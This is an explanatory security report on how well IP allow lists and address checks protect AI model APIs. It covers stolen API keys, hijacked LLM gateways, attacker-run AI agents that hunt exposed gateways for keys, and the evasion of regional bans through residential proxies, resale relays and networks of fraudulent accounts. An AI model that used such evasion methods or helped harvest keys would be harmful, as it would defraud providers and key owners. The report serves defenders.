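The same applies to CrowdStrike's case. The attacker began with a long-term access key and at first couldn't reach the models, but then obtained temporary credentials, raised the account's permissions and completed the remaining steps for model access through AWS's management website. A rule that covered only calls to models wouldn't have blocked any of those steps, and someone with enough permissions could have removed the rule before making the first call. Business Standard doesn't report where the attacker connected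 from during those steps, so it is hard to judge whether a rule covering the whole account would have worked.

Thieves also create new credentials. UNC6993 tried to generate more API keys in its victims' cloud projects and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges. Another attacker got around rate limits by continually creating and deleting temporary service accounts, a method Google calls "burn and rotate". An allow list for the whole organisation applies to every new key, but a list attached to a single key doesn't protect against new ones if they start without a list, as they do at Novita AI.

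Some thefts don't involve a key at all. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Pillar Security ran decoy AI servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions (Cohen and Fogel, 2026, *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*), an average of 972 a day (Techzine, *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*).

Pillar Security linked the campaign to three cooperating groups. One searched the internet for exposed servers. The operation then checked what those servers offered and resold access. The shop, silver.inc, advertised more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below official prices, according to Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*.

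The searchers looked for servers that anyone could use without a key, among other targets. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) mentions unauthenticated APIs and development servers that their owners had left exposed. An allow list at OpenAI or Anthropic would not have stopped these requests, because they went to servers the owners ran themselves. A firewall rule on the server that admitted only the owner's network would have blocked the searchers.

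Requiring a key would also have stopped anyone who didn't have one, and a server that uses both a key and an allow list is safer than a server that uses only one of them. The 35,000 attempts were made on decoys, so they indicate how much searching was going on, but not how many real servers the groups found or how much money the owners of those servers lost.

### Are there any comparisons with and without a list?

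None of these reports compares model API customers who had an allow list with customers who didn't. This may be partly because the control is new in some places. Anthropic's beta, for example, began after the October break-ins and after Google's report came out.

The nearest thing to a comparison involves a different kind of service. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens for Drift, a Salesloft chat tool that connects to customer databases at Salesforce. Konthalapally's *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue* reports that they used the tokens to get into the Salesforce data of over 700 organisations.

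The login software company Okta was another target. In *The Salesloft incident*, Okta describes finding logged attempts to access its Salesforce data with a stolen Drift token. The attempts failed because the requests came from an unauthorised address. Okta calls this restriction on addresses the most important control that prevented the breach.

This is good evidence that an address check can block the use of a stolen token in a real attack. The attackers had a credential that worked elsewhere, but when they tried it from their own network, they got no access. Model API keys are also bearer credentials, so there is no obvious reason the check would work differently for them.

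Okta's case is much weaker evidence of how often the check works. Okta is one organisation, and nobody has published how many of the 700 victims had address restrictions, or how many other companies escaped because of them. Okta also had unusually favourable conditions. Its *First Drift, now Gainsight* points out that Drift used known addresses, which Salesloft had made available before the attack. A company whose programs run on a platform with changing addresses couldn't have set up the same rule so easily.

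The 2024 thefts from customers of Snowflake, which stores companies' data, appear to offer a larger sample. Mandiant and Snowflake notified roughly 165 customers that they might have been exposed. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the customers whose data the attackers reached hadn't restricted access to trusted networks. If one in ten Snowflake customers had used such a restriction and it made no difference, about 16 of 165 victims should have had one. Finding none would therefore look like strong evidence that the restriction works.

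But the same victims also lacked multifactor authentication, and their stolen passwords still worked. Many of the passwords had not been changed for as long as four years, according to Mandiant research quoted by TechTarget. A customer careful enough to restrict addresses would probably have turned on multifactor authentication too. An allow list, multifactor authentication or changed passwords might each have stopped the attackers, but we can't separate their effects because every victim in the sample lacked all three.

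The incident reports on model access have a different bias. Most come from companies that sell security products and see customers after something has gone wrong. A theft that an allow list stopped at the first request would produce no large bill and might never reach an investigator, so the reports would make allow lists look less common and less useful than they are. Decoys could bias the evidence the other way, because decoys that anyone can find attract thieves who test thousands of keys automatically, while a thief who has chosen a particular company may send requests from inside its network.

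Thieves now use home connections and rented servers because most keys work from any address. If many more customers had allow lists, some thieves would look for a way to use a registered address, and others would move on to unprotected keys. The October case suggests that some would move on, since its thief tested keys from several organisations in a minute and had little reason to spend time on one that failed.

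Model providers could measure much of this from their own records. They know which customers enforce lists, which report stolen keys and how often requests with a valid key come from an unregistered address. A fair comparison would match customers by size and by how they store their keys, and would count both the legitimate requests that the lists refused and the refused requests that used stolen keys.

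## How can an unauthorised caller arrive from a registered address?

A company that relies on an allow list is making an inference in three steps:

1. The request came from a registered address.
2. Only the company's systems use that address.
3. The caller therefore belongs to the company.

A caller might falsify the address, share it with the company, or work through one of the company's own machines. A caller using a false or shared address still needs a stolen API key, because the endpoint checks both the address and the key. A caller who gets one of the company's programs to send the request may not need a key, since the program adds it.

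### Writing a false source address

*A Weakness in the 4.2BSD Unix TCP/IP Software* (Morris, 1985) describes a version of Unix in which each machine kept a list of trusted machines, whose users could run commands on it without a password. The server checked only whether the source address of a request was on its list. But the sending machine writes that address itself, and the server could not tell where a packet really came from.

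The forger still had to open a connection, and in TCP, the protocol Unix used, that takes three messages. The caller sends a starting number, the server acknowledges it and sends its own, and the caller acknowledges the server's number. If the forger uses a trusted machine's address, the server's reply goes to that machine, so the forger has to guess the server's number.

On 4.2BSD, the TCP initial sequence number was easy to predict because it rose by 128 every second and by 64 after each connection. A forger could open an ordinary connection, see the current number and work out the next one. The forger would not see the output of a command sent this way, but the command could still do damage.

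Bellovin, then at Bell Labs, analysed the problem in a 1989 paper and reprinted it with new comments about fifteen years later. The reprint, *A Look Back at “Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite”*, includes a calculation of whether a faster counter would help. At 250,000 steps a second, a forger who could predict the timing to within 10 milliseconds would have 2,500 numbers to choose from. With one guess every five seconds, the chance of success is about 45% after 7,500 seconds and 99.9% after a day.

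According to Bellovin, few people paid attention to Morris's idea until Kevin Mitnick used it to attack Tsutomu Shimomura's computers. Bellovin later proposed using a cryptographic function to give each connection its own series of sequence numbers, so that watching one connection doesn't help to predict another. If all 32 bits are unpredictable, a blind guess has one chance in about 4.3 billion of being right. Even so, *Defending Against Sequence Number Attacks*, the RFC Editor memo containing this proposal, calls cryptographic authentication "the right answer".

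Model APIs add another obstacle because they use TLS. The caller and the endpoint each contribute a random value, and each needs the other's to compute the encryption keys. A forger who never receives the endpoint's reply can't compute them, so even a lucky guess at the TCP number wouldn't be enough to send a request. (A forged forwarded-address header avoids this problem, but works only if the endpoint trusts what callers write there.)

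Networks can also stop false addresses at the source. Morris suggested that the machines connecting networks should reject packets whose source address doesn't match the network they came from. Cloud companies have a similar safeguard. They generally use address translation to connect customers' servers to the internet, so customers can't put someone else's address on their packets (Pauley, Domico and colleagues, 2025, *Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale*).

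### Diverting the replies

A forger could receive the missing replies by changing the route they take. The internet consists of many separately run networks, called autonomous systems, which tell their neighbours which blocks of addresses they can reach. *Survey on Security Issues in Cloud Computing and Associated Mitigation Techniques* (2012) describes prefix hijacking, in which a network falsely announces a block and receives traffic meant for someone else.

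If a hijacker announced the block containing a company's egress address, and the announcement reached the model provider's network, the endpoint's replies to that address would go to the hijacker, who could then complete the TCP and TLS exchanges. In an ordinary API connection, only the endpoint has to prove its identity with a certificate, so a hijacker who also had the company's API key could use the model and read its answers.

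Diverting the route wouldn't reveal the key, though. If the hijacker instead diverted traffic on its way to the provider, the company's program would connect to the wrong machine, find that the machine had no valid certificate for the provider's name, and stop before sending the key. To get the key this way, the hijacker would also need a fraudulent certificate.

The attack is also easy to notice, because the company's own requests would start to fail as their replies went to the hijacker too. Most networks ignore IPv4 announcements for blocks smaller than a /24, so the false route would normally cover at least 256 addresses and might disrupt several organisations. Networks can reject many false announcements by checking them against signed records of which network may announce each block. A company can ask its internet provider whether such a record covers its egress address.

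Bellovin said for years that routing attacks were the only ones in the 1989 paper that nobody had seen in practice, but he later had to withdraw the remark. Such attacks are a danger to some targets, but published reports of stolen model access show no sign of them. Someone who can manipulate internet routes could probably make more money from other attacks than they would save on model charges.

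### Sharing an address with strangers

An unauthorised caller can share a registered address by becoming a customer of the same hosting company as the authorised caller. Platforms that run customers' programs often place several customers on one machine and give them all its public address. *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-tenant Public Clouds* (2015) describes this arrangement as common. On the hosting platform Heroku, the study used shared addresses as one of two clues that its programs had ended up on the same machine.

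When a company registers such an address, other customers of the platform can send requests from it too. If the platform uses a few addresses for all its customers in a region, a thief only has to open an account in that region. If each machine has its own address, the thief's code also has to run on the same machine as the company's. In both cases, even the shortest list that covers the company's own traffic can admit outsiders.

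Commercial VPNs cause the same problem. A small firm whose staff work from home might register a VPN's exit address to avoid updating the list whenever someone's home IP address changes. Every other subscriber who uses that exit then has a registered address too. A VPN that the firm runs for itself is safer because only people with an account at the firm can use the exit.

The number of strangers sharing a registered address can also grow without the customer changing anything. Hsu and colleagues found that the share of traffic from massively shared IPv4 addresses rose steadily between January 2024 and October 2025. Most of this traffic came from ordinary internet providers, so the risk is greatest for companies that register employees' home connections. A proposal from May 2026 would give network operators a standard way to report which ranges are shared, but Hsu and colleagues say it is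 unclear how widely operators will adopt it.

The defence is an egress address used by only one customer. Hosting companies often advertise "static" addresses, but "static" only means that the address doesn't change, so a customer should ask whether anyone else's traffic leaves through it.

### Inheriting an old address

IPv4 addresses are scarce, so cloud companies reuse them. When a customer shuts down a server, its address usually goes back into a pool for the next customer. AWS picks addresses from its pool more or less at random and waits 30 minutes before reusing one, according to earlier research that Pauley and colleagues cite. If the first customer has left the address on an allow list, the next customer's calls will come from a registered address.

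That tenant is almost certainly a stranger who doesn't have the key. The mistake matters only if someone who has stolen the key also gets the address. Pauley and colleagues call attacks of this kind "exceedingly difficult" and say nobody has yet observed one in practice. The attacker has to receive the right address by chance and then discover which services accept it.

A thief with a stolen API key can tell from the key which provider to call, but getting a registered address is a matter of luck. *Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* (2022), an earlier study by Pauley's group, helps to estimate the odds. The researchers launched over 3 million servers in one AWS region over 101 days and received 1.5 million different addresses. That was 56% of the available pool, which implies a pool of about 2.7 million.

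If a company had left one of those addresses on its list, a thief who rented 1,000 addresses would have about a 0.04% chance of getting it. A thief who repeated the whole study would have about a 56% chance, or a 96% chance of getting at least one if the company had forgotten four. But the thief would also have to try the key from each address, and the provider should easily notice a single key failing from hundreds of thousands of addresses.

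The same study shows how often companies forget old addresses. The researchers received over 5 million messages from cloud services, many containing sensitive data intended for previous tenants. They also found 5,446 exploitable domain names, including 23 among the 1,000 most popular. These were all forgotten instructions to send data to an address. The researchers didn't examine allow lists at model providers, but a company that forgets to remove an address from its public domain records could easily forget to remove it from an allow list too.

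Cloud companies can make the search harder. Pauley and colleagues designed a way of assigning addresses that limits how many different addresses scanner-like accounts can collect, even if one person controls many accounts. In their tests, it reduced the attacker's success by 83.8% compared with cloud companies' current methods.

Customers have simpler remedies. Pauley and McDaniel's *Cloud Squatting* suggests reserving addresses, which customers keep until they release them, or bringing the organisation's own range to the cloud. Some clouds also offer IPv6 addresses, which are so plentiful that nobody has to reuse them. A customer who gives up an address should delete it from the allow list first. OpenAI can take up to 15 minutes to apply a deletion, so AWS's 30-minute delay would cover a customer who released the address and deleted it from the list at the same time, but not one who left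 the deletion until the next day.

Reuse also complicates investigations. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warns that a cloud address used in an attack may later belong to a harmless service. A registered address in last month's log may already have belonged to someone else when the request was made, so an investigator needs the cloud company's assignment records as well as the current allow list.

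### Registering more addresses than the company uses

Suppose a company's servers use four egress addresses and an administrator registers the /16 around them. The list then allows 65,536 addresses, of which 65,532 are not the company's.

| Entry on the allow list | Addresses admitted | Surplus when the company needs four |
|---|---|---|
| Four single addresses | 4 | 0 |
| One /28 | 16 | 12 |
| One /24 | 256 | 252 |
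| One /16 | 65,536 | 65,532 |

A /30 contains four addresses and has to start at a multiple of four. It can cover addresses ending in .4 to .7, but covering .6 to .9 with a single range requires a /28. Registering the four addresses separately avoids the larger range and uses only four entries on the list.

The surplus matters most in a cloud, where anyone can rent an address. If the company keeps its four addresses and registers only those, a thief can't rent any of them. But suppose it has registered a /16 in a region like the one Pauley's group studied, and a tenth of the block, about 6,550 addresses, is free. About one in 410 addresses drawn at random from a pool of 2.7 million would then be registered. A thief could rent 410 addresses in an afternoon, without waiting for the company to make another mistake.

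Some advice makes companies more likely to register addresses they don't control. Novita AI tells customers with changing egress addresses to register a CIDR range that covers "the whole block", or to find and add each address. The range is convenient but safe only if the company controls the whole block.

### A hijacked gateway that made no model calls

Even an exclusive address and a narrow range don't help if an outsider controls a machine inside the range. A gateway is an attractive target because it already has permission to call models. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* reproduces a July 2026 report by the security company Darktrace about one such machine. The machine ran LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, on an AWS virtual machine whose role gave it access to Amazon Bedrock.

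The machine accepted remote login attempts from any IPv4 address (0.0.0.0/0). Darktrace recorded many short connections that looked like attempts to guess a password, but couldn't confirm that any had succeeded. On June 12, 2026, the machine downloaded a file that appeared to contain XMRig, a program for mining cryptocurrency. A few minutes later, it began connecting repeatedly to a mining service.

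Darktrace doesn't report any model calls from the gateway. The intruder seems to have wanted the gateway's processor, and may not have known or cared what else the gateway could do. A security executive quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) called the incident a type of cloud intrusion familiar since at least 2018. The executive thought the gateway mattered because an intruder could have reached much more from it.

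The next day, someone tried to use Bedrock, but not from the gateway. According to KBI.Media, the caller used a separate AWS user's long-term access key to try to list the models, run one and create a new user. The attempts to list and run models failed. Darktrace also saw this user's credentials used from an address that appeared to be in Vietnam, although the user's activity normally came from Amazon addresses. Darktrace found too little evidence to connect the two incidents.

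The case is therefore good evidence that intruders reach gateways inside a company's network, but not that they use those gateways to get past an allow list. If the intruder had called a model from the gateway, the request would have come from the usual source address with valid credentials. GuardDuty's alert for copied credentials wouldn't have helped either, because the credentials would have been used on the machine AWS issued them to.

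### Taking the keys or using the gateway

Other attackers have tried to steal the keys. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on another LiteLLM gateway. The intruder probably combined a flaw that can let outsiders skip the login with one that lets logged-in users run commands. The intruder searched the gateway's settings in memory for provider keys and the gateway's master key, then used the database password to copy more credentials. This intruder installed mining software too.

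The stolen records could include two kinds of key. A provider key works directly at OpenAI or Anthropic, so an allow list there would refuse it from an unregistered address. The gateway issues virtual keys, which its users send it instead of a provider key. If the gateway is open to the internet, a thief can send it a virtual key from anywhere. The gateway then forwards the request from its registered address with a provider key.

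A thief can send requests through a gateway without controlling it, and the provider can't tell those requests from an employee's. This is a strong reason to keep a gateway behind a VPN or give it its own allow list, even if the provider already has one.

Replacing a stolen key may not be enough either. In a second case, Microsoft found that an intruder had altered RAGFlow, a program for answering questions from a company's documents, so that it sent the intruder any new provider key an administrator entered. The change could survive a restart. An allow list would limit the damage only if the intruder used the key from an address outside the list.

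Attackers now use AI agents to search for exposed AI gateways. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) summarises a report by Amazon, whose decoy servers received the agents' working notes between October 3 and November 5, 2026. The agents looked for LiteLLM and similar software with default passwords, unfinished installations or open management pages. They extracted provider keys, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool.

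The agents graded their findings as level 1 for a lead, level 2 for a key that had made a successful API call, and level 3 for a measurable gain such as money to spend. Adding a key to a pool suggests that the attackers meant to use it away from the gateway, where an allow list at the provider would hinder them. But the attackers also used stolen keys to run the models that did the searching, so a campaign like this has a strong reason to adapt if many keys work only from their owners' networks.

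The security company Sekoia ran a decoy server with Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. One attacker stole its credentials and also tried to misuse its AI agent. On a real server, any model requests from that agent would have come from the owner's address.

Microsoft recommends protecting gateways as carefully as a company's most sensitive stores of secrets. Its advice includes requiring a login on every part of the gateway, keeping management pages off the internet and giving each team a virtual key with a spending limit. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* also recommends installing LiteLLM 1.84.0 or later and restricting the gateway's outgoing connections. Restricting connections could have stopped the gateway in Darktrace's case from reaching the mining service, but not from calling Bedrock, which it needed for normal operation.

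### Getting an application to send the request

Many applications fetch a web page or file from an address that a user supplies. If the application doesn't restrict the destination, an outsider can use it to contact services they couldn't reach directly. This is called server-side request forgery, and the resulting request has the application's source address.

An outsider who exploits a flaw to make an application send requests may still not get an answer from a model. A normal model request needs an API key in a header and a question in the body, and many of these flaws let the outsider choose only the destination. The danger is greater if the application can reach an internal gateway that doesn't require a key, or the cloud's metadata service, from which a virtual machine collects its credentials. According to Digital Matters, the agents in Amazon's report tried to reach metadata services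 this way.

In the RAGFlow case, Microsoft saw the program fetch an address that the attacker had supplied, which may have been only a preliminary test for this flaw. Several days later the attacker was able to run code on RAGFlow, but Microsoft has little confidence about which vulnerability allowed that. To prevent requests like this fetch, developers can limit the destinations an application may contact and block access to the metadata service if the application doesn't need it.

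A public chatbot can send requests for outsiders even if it has no flaw. If a shop's support bot passes every visitor's question to a model, a visitor can ask it to write an essay or a computer program. The request goes out from the shop's registered address with the shop's key, so it passes both checks. The shop can limit each visitor's usage and instruct the model to refuse unrelated questions, but the allow list can't filter those questions out.

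### Insiders

An employee may already have the key and the network access that an outside thief has to obtain. Novita AI acknowledges that its network policy doesn't prevent an insider from "routing traffic through an allowed source". An employee who finds a production key in a shared folder can use it from the office if the office and the servers share an egress address. They could also set up a relay in the office and sell access through it.

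If production servers have a separate egress address, and only that address is registered for their keys, an employee needs access to a production server as well as the key to make an unauthorised call. For legitimate use in the office, personal keys show who sent each request, and a spending limit on each key restricts what one person can spend. An administrator who can edit the allow list can still bypass these controls, so someone else should review changes to it.

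### Which routes require the least access?

The table lists the routes by how much access they need, starting with the least. The order is partly a judgement, especially for insiders, who already have access.

| Route | What the caller needs | Stolen provider key needed? | Documented against model APIs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | A web browser | No | A consequence of the design, not a reported theft |
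| Shared egress | An account with the same platform or VPN | Yes | No reported case |
| Over-broad range | A rented server in the range | Yes | No reported case, though thieves do test keys from rented servers |
| Reused cloud address | Many rented addresses and luck | Yes | No; Pauley and colleagues knew of no case against any service |
| Virtual key | A stolen virtual key and a gateway open to the internet | No | Microsoft reports theft of the records, but not use of the keys |
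| Server-side request forgery | A flaw in an application | Sometimes | Attempts to get credentials, but no reported model calls |
| Compromised server or gateway | The ability to run programs on it | No | Yes for break-ins; Sekoia saw attempted misuse of an agent on a decoy |
| Insider | A job or account at the company | Sometimes | Novita AI warns of it, but gives no case |
| Route diversion | Influence over internet routes | Yes | No reported case |

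A false source address is not in the table because it can't complete a TLS connection without another method of receiving the replies.

The lack of reported cases for the routes near the top is weak evidence that they are rare. A request from a shared address or an over-broad range passes the check and leaves an ordinary log entry, so the owner might notice only the bill and blame one of the company's own programs. Intrusions into gateways are easier to document because they leave evidence on the machine, such as mining software and altered files.

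A company can stop unauthorised calls that come through shared egress, over-broad ranges or reused addresses mostly by managing its addresses well, at little cost. Calls through its own machines are harder to stop, because a working gateway has to be able to call the model. Spending limits and records of each user's requests help more with these calls than a narrower range does.

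## Can address checks keep out banned customers or whole countries?

A model provider that wants to keep out a banned customer, or everyone in a particular country, has a harder task than a company that registers its own egress addresses. The company has a short list to get right and knows which machines use each address. The provider sells to the public, so it has to accept callers it doesn't know and estimate from each address where the caller is and whether to trust that network.

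For these checks, providers can buy location databases, which give a country, and often a city, for each range of addresses. They can also buy reputation lists of addresses that have sent spam or attacks, or that belong to VPNs and hosting companies. A company's staff can correct a mistake in its own allow list, but a person whom a location database puts in the wrong country may not know that the database exists.

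### How an address gets a country

An IP address doesn't contain a location, so the companies that compile these databases combine several kinds of evidence:

- **Registration records** name the organisation that holds a block of addresses and usually give a country. But an international company can register a block in one country and use it in another.
- **Operators' own files** state where an operator uses each of its ranges. They are often the best source, though an operator can write whatever it likes.
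- **Timing** can rule out distant places. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if a test server in Frankfurt gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the other machine is at most 1,000 km away. It could be in Warsaw but not in Moscow. A slow reply shows much less, because a nearby machine may simply have a bad connection.

Looking up an address's location usually gives the right country, though often the wrong city. The country can also be wrong when traffic joins the internet far from the user. The cruise ship passengers with addresses from Starlink's Miami hub would appear to be in the United States wherever the ship was. Mobile networks often send a roaming customer's traffic through the customer's home country before it reaches the internet, so an American visitor using a phone in Shanghai can also appear to be in the United States.

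A low error rate still affects many customers of a large provider. If a provider had 10 million lawful customers and its database wrongly placed 0.1% of them in a blocked country, 10,000 would lose access. Even a perfect database would locate only the connection that delivered the request, which may not be the caller's own.

### Renting a household's connection

A residential proxy service rents out the internet connections of ordinary homes. It needs software on a device in each home. Some people install the software for money, others get it inside a free app without realising, and some services use devices infected with malware. A request then takes these steps:

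1. The customer sends the request to the proxy company's server and asks for an exit in, say, Ohio.
2. The server chooses a household device in Ohio and passes the request to it.
3. The device opens a connection to the model endpoint, which receives the household's address.
4. The answer returns by the same route.

The location database correctly places the household in Ohio, so a country block lets the request through. A deny list doesn't help much either, because the customer can switch to a different household as soon as the provider blocks the first. The block also affects the people living in the first household and, if their internet provider uses carrier-grade NAT, may affect hundreds of their neighbours.

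The largest services advertise more than 100 million addresses. These totals can overstate the number of homes, because a household whose address changes daily would add about 30 addresses in a month.

A narrow allow list still works, because a thief with millions of household addresses doesn't have the one fixed address that a company has registered for its servers. An office address is less safe to register. If an employee's phone contains the proxy software and joins the office Wi-Fi, the proxy company's customers can send requests from the office's egress address. A thief would have to find that address among all the others, but the risk is a good reason to register the servers' address and not the one that staff phones use.

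Providers can try to detect these proxies by buying access to the proxy services and recording the addresses that the traffic comes from, but the list goes out of date as households' IP addresses change. They can also compare delays. The household device completes the TCP exchange itself, so the endpoint might get its reply in 30 milliseconds. The device usually forwards the encrypted TLS exchange to the real caller, who may be on another continent, so that reply might take 250 milliseconds. A large gap suggests that something is forwarding the traffic. However, a reseller who runs a relay in Ohio can start a new TLS connection there, so the measured delay doesn't include the distance between the relay and the reseller's customers.

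### Rules about countries and owners

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict their services by region. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in China, Russia, Iran and some other places can't reach OpenAI's official API directly. OpenAI also warns that it may suspend accounts for using its API in an unsupported country or reselling it there.

Anthropic's rules depend on ownership as well as location. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended Anthropic's ban to organisations controlled by companies from unsupported regions, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies. Anthropic said companies from these regions had been getting access through subsidiaries in other countries.

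Many people learned of this rule only in November 2026, when Telegram channels and Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that the rule had been in force since 2025.

Address checks cannot enforce a rule about ownership. If a Beijing company owns a Dutch company that owns a firm in Singapore, the firm's requests still come from Singapore. Ant Group and ByteDance reportedly used overseas entities and cloud services to reach Claude (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*), and a better location database would not have found them.

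### 24,000 accounts

The most detailed disclosure by a provider is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It accuses three Chinese AI companies of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Together they had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic gives |
|---|---|---|
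| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

The companies bought access from commercial proxy services that resell Claude. These services ran networks of accounts across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. One network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The companies' requests were harder to pick out because the network mixed them with those of unrelated customers.

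The totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary developer could easily reach. The average hides differences between accounts, but it helps explain why a limit on each account would not have been enough. The similarity between accounts exposed the campaigns. Anthropic describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

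Anthropic lists "IP address correlation" among its evidence, along with request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It doesn't explain the term, which presumably means finding accounts that used the same or related addresses. An address can help link accounts even if its apparent country is false. For example, 300 accounts that rotate through the same 40 addresses and pay with the same three cards probably have one operator.

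Addresses alone would be a poor basis for linking accounts, since much ordinary traffic comes from shared addresses. Two students in a dormitory, for example, may have the same address but no other connection. A shared payment card or a matching pattern of prompts is stronger evidence.

Anthropic competes with the three companies, and outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts because its report doesn't include the underlying records. The figures are still useful evidence about address checks, because Anthropic has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many accounts got past its own controls.

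Later disclosures suggest that evasion continued. In October 2026, Anthropic told investors that customers who broke its rules had generated an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Anthropic also warned that some users might return through replacement accounts.

In *Claude封号简史*, a Chinese history of Claude bans, 袁 (2026) puts that revenue at $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion and assumes that much of it came from Chinese users. That may be true, but the estimate covers violations of every kind, and the filing doesn't identify the customers.

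### Buying access through a relay

Many relays sell access to the same models, so an excluded user doesn't need to run a proxy or open false accounts. The user connects to the relay from home, and the relay forwards the request from an address in a supported country. Some relays use stolen keys, while others use accounts their operators opened.

Zhang and colleagues looked for such services, which they call shadow APIs, in the code that researchers publish with their papers. They began with papers from two AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects that used language model APIs, including 21 that used a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for other code that called the same endpoints, and in all found 17 services and 187 papers that used them. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where providers restrict access.

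This is good evidence that people get around regional restrictions, even people who publish their code under their own names. It can't be used to estimate how many researchers gave up or chose an unrestricted model, because their code contains no shadow API.

Buyers often didn't get the model they paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints at three of the services with a method that identifies a model from its characteristic answers. Eleven failed the test, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the shadow APIs. Individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had closed by the time the paper came out.

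A newer audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found more mixed results. It tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, comparing their answers to factual questions with official answers from the same period. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, a gap that large could be chance (p = 0.07). In repeat tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 combinations of relay and model switched between passing and failing.

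Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, 60,000 extra tokens would add 30 cents to a request. Wu and colleagues could compare reported usage with account balances at six relays, and one of the six charged for extra tokens.

Their sample is probably a poor guide to the relays that excluded users depend on most. It included only services that had an English interface and took cards or PayPal, and the researchers sent every request from the United States. But every relay of this kind can read and keep everything its customers send, because it has to decrypt each request before forwarding it.

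From November 20, 2026, OpenAI requires approval for third-party services that give users direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). This rule could identify resellers that operate openly, but a relay that hides its customers behind ordinary-looking accounts is unlikely to apply for approval.

### Is a leaky block worth having?

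Supporters of address checks can point out that they cost little and stop people who make no effort to get around them. Everyone else has to find a VPN, a proxy or a relay, and each of these can fail. 袁 describes Chinese users who study IP addresses, time zones and language settings to try to keep their accounts, and a market in ready-made accounts for those who would rather pay. An operator of 20,000 accounts needs plausible addresses for all of them. If the operator saves money, for example by reusing a few exits, the provider has a way to link the accounts.

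However, the buyer may not bear the added cost. Half of the relays in Wu and colleagues' sample charged less than the official API, so an excluded user might pay less than a lawful customer but get worse answers. For a large AI company that wants training data, proxies are probably a minor expense.

Relying on these checks is harder to justify when a provider bans people based on an address. *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN* (Jin, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reported that in October 2026 Claude users complained of mass bans for using VPNs. Anthropic had not announced a change of policy, and users can't usually see why they lost an account, so the VPN may not have been the cause in every case. But a traveller using a VPN on hotel Wi-Fi may well come through the same VPN exit as someone in a blocked country.

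Anthropic reports that between January and June 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The reversals equal about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. Neither percentage measures the rate of wrongful bans, because someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal for each one, and a lawful user may open a new account or go to a competitor instead of appealing. The figures also cover bans for every reason, so they don't show how many people lost access because of their location.

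A provider can reduce the harm by responding to a suspicious address with a further check instead of an immediate ban. Refusing one request is also much easier to correct than closing an account, because a customer who gets an error in an airport can try again from home.

### What identity checks add

Anthropic already requires anyone opening a Claude account to receive a code at a phone number from a supported location, according to its *Verify your phone number*. This additional location check stops someone who has only a VPN, but not someone who buys a ready-made account.

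Since April 2026, Anthropic has also asked some users to prove who they are. They must show an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Someone who verifies an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Unauthorised resale or access from an unsupported region can lead to a check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026).

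Identity checks make replacement accounts much more expensive. A network of 20,000 accounts can reuse addresses and payment cards, but if every account had to pass and each document worked only once, it would need 20,000 people willing to show their faces, or very good forgeries. Anthropic doesn't check every account, so a network may need far fewer. A person can also pass the check and then sell access to the account, because the documents only establish who opened it and later requests carry only a key.

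An identity document is also weak evidence of the facts that Anthropic's rules depend on. A passport shows citizenship, not where its holder lives or who owns the holder's employer. The regional ban covers a Canadian living in Shanghai but not a Chinese citizen who lives in Canada and works for a Canadian company. A registration number helps more with companies, but Anthropic would still have to trace the owners, possibly through several countries.

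The reported results are inconsistent. According to EconoTimes, some users said they kept using Claude after checks involving Chinese passports, while another said they were approved on October 31, then reviewed again on November 12 and had their account closed. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected similar complaints from people with Russian documents.

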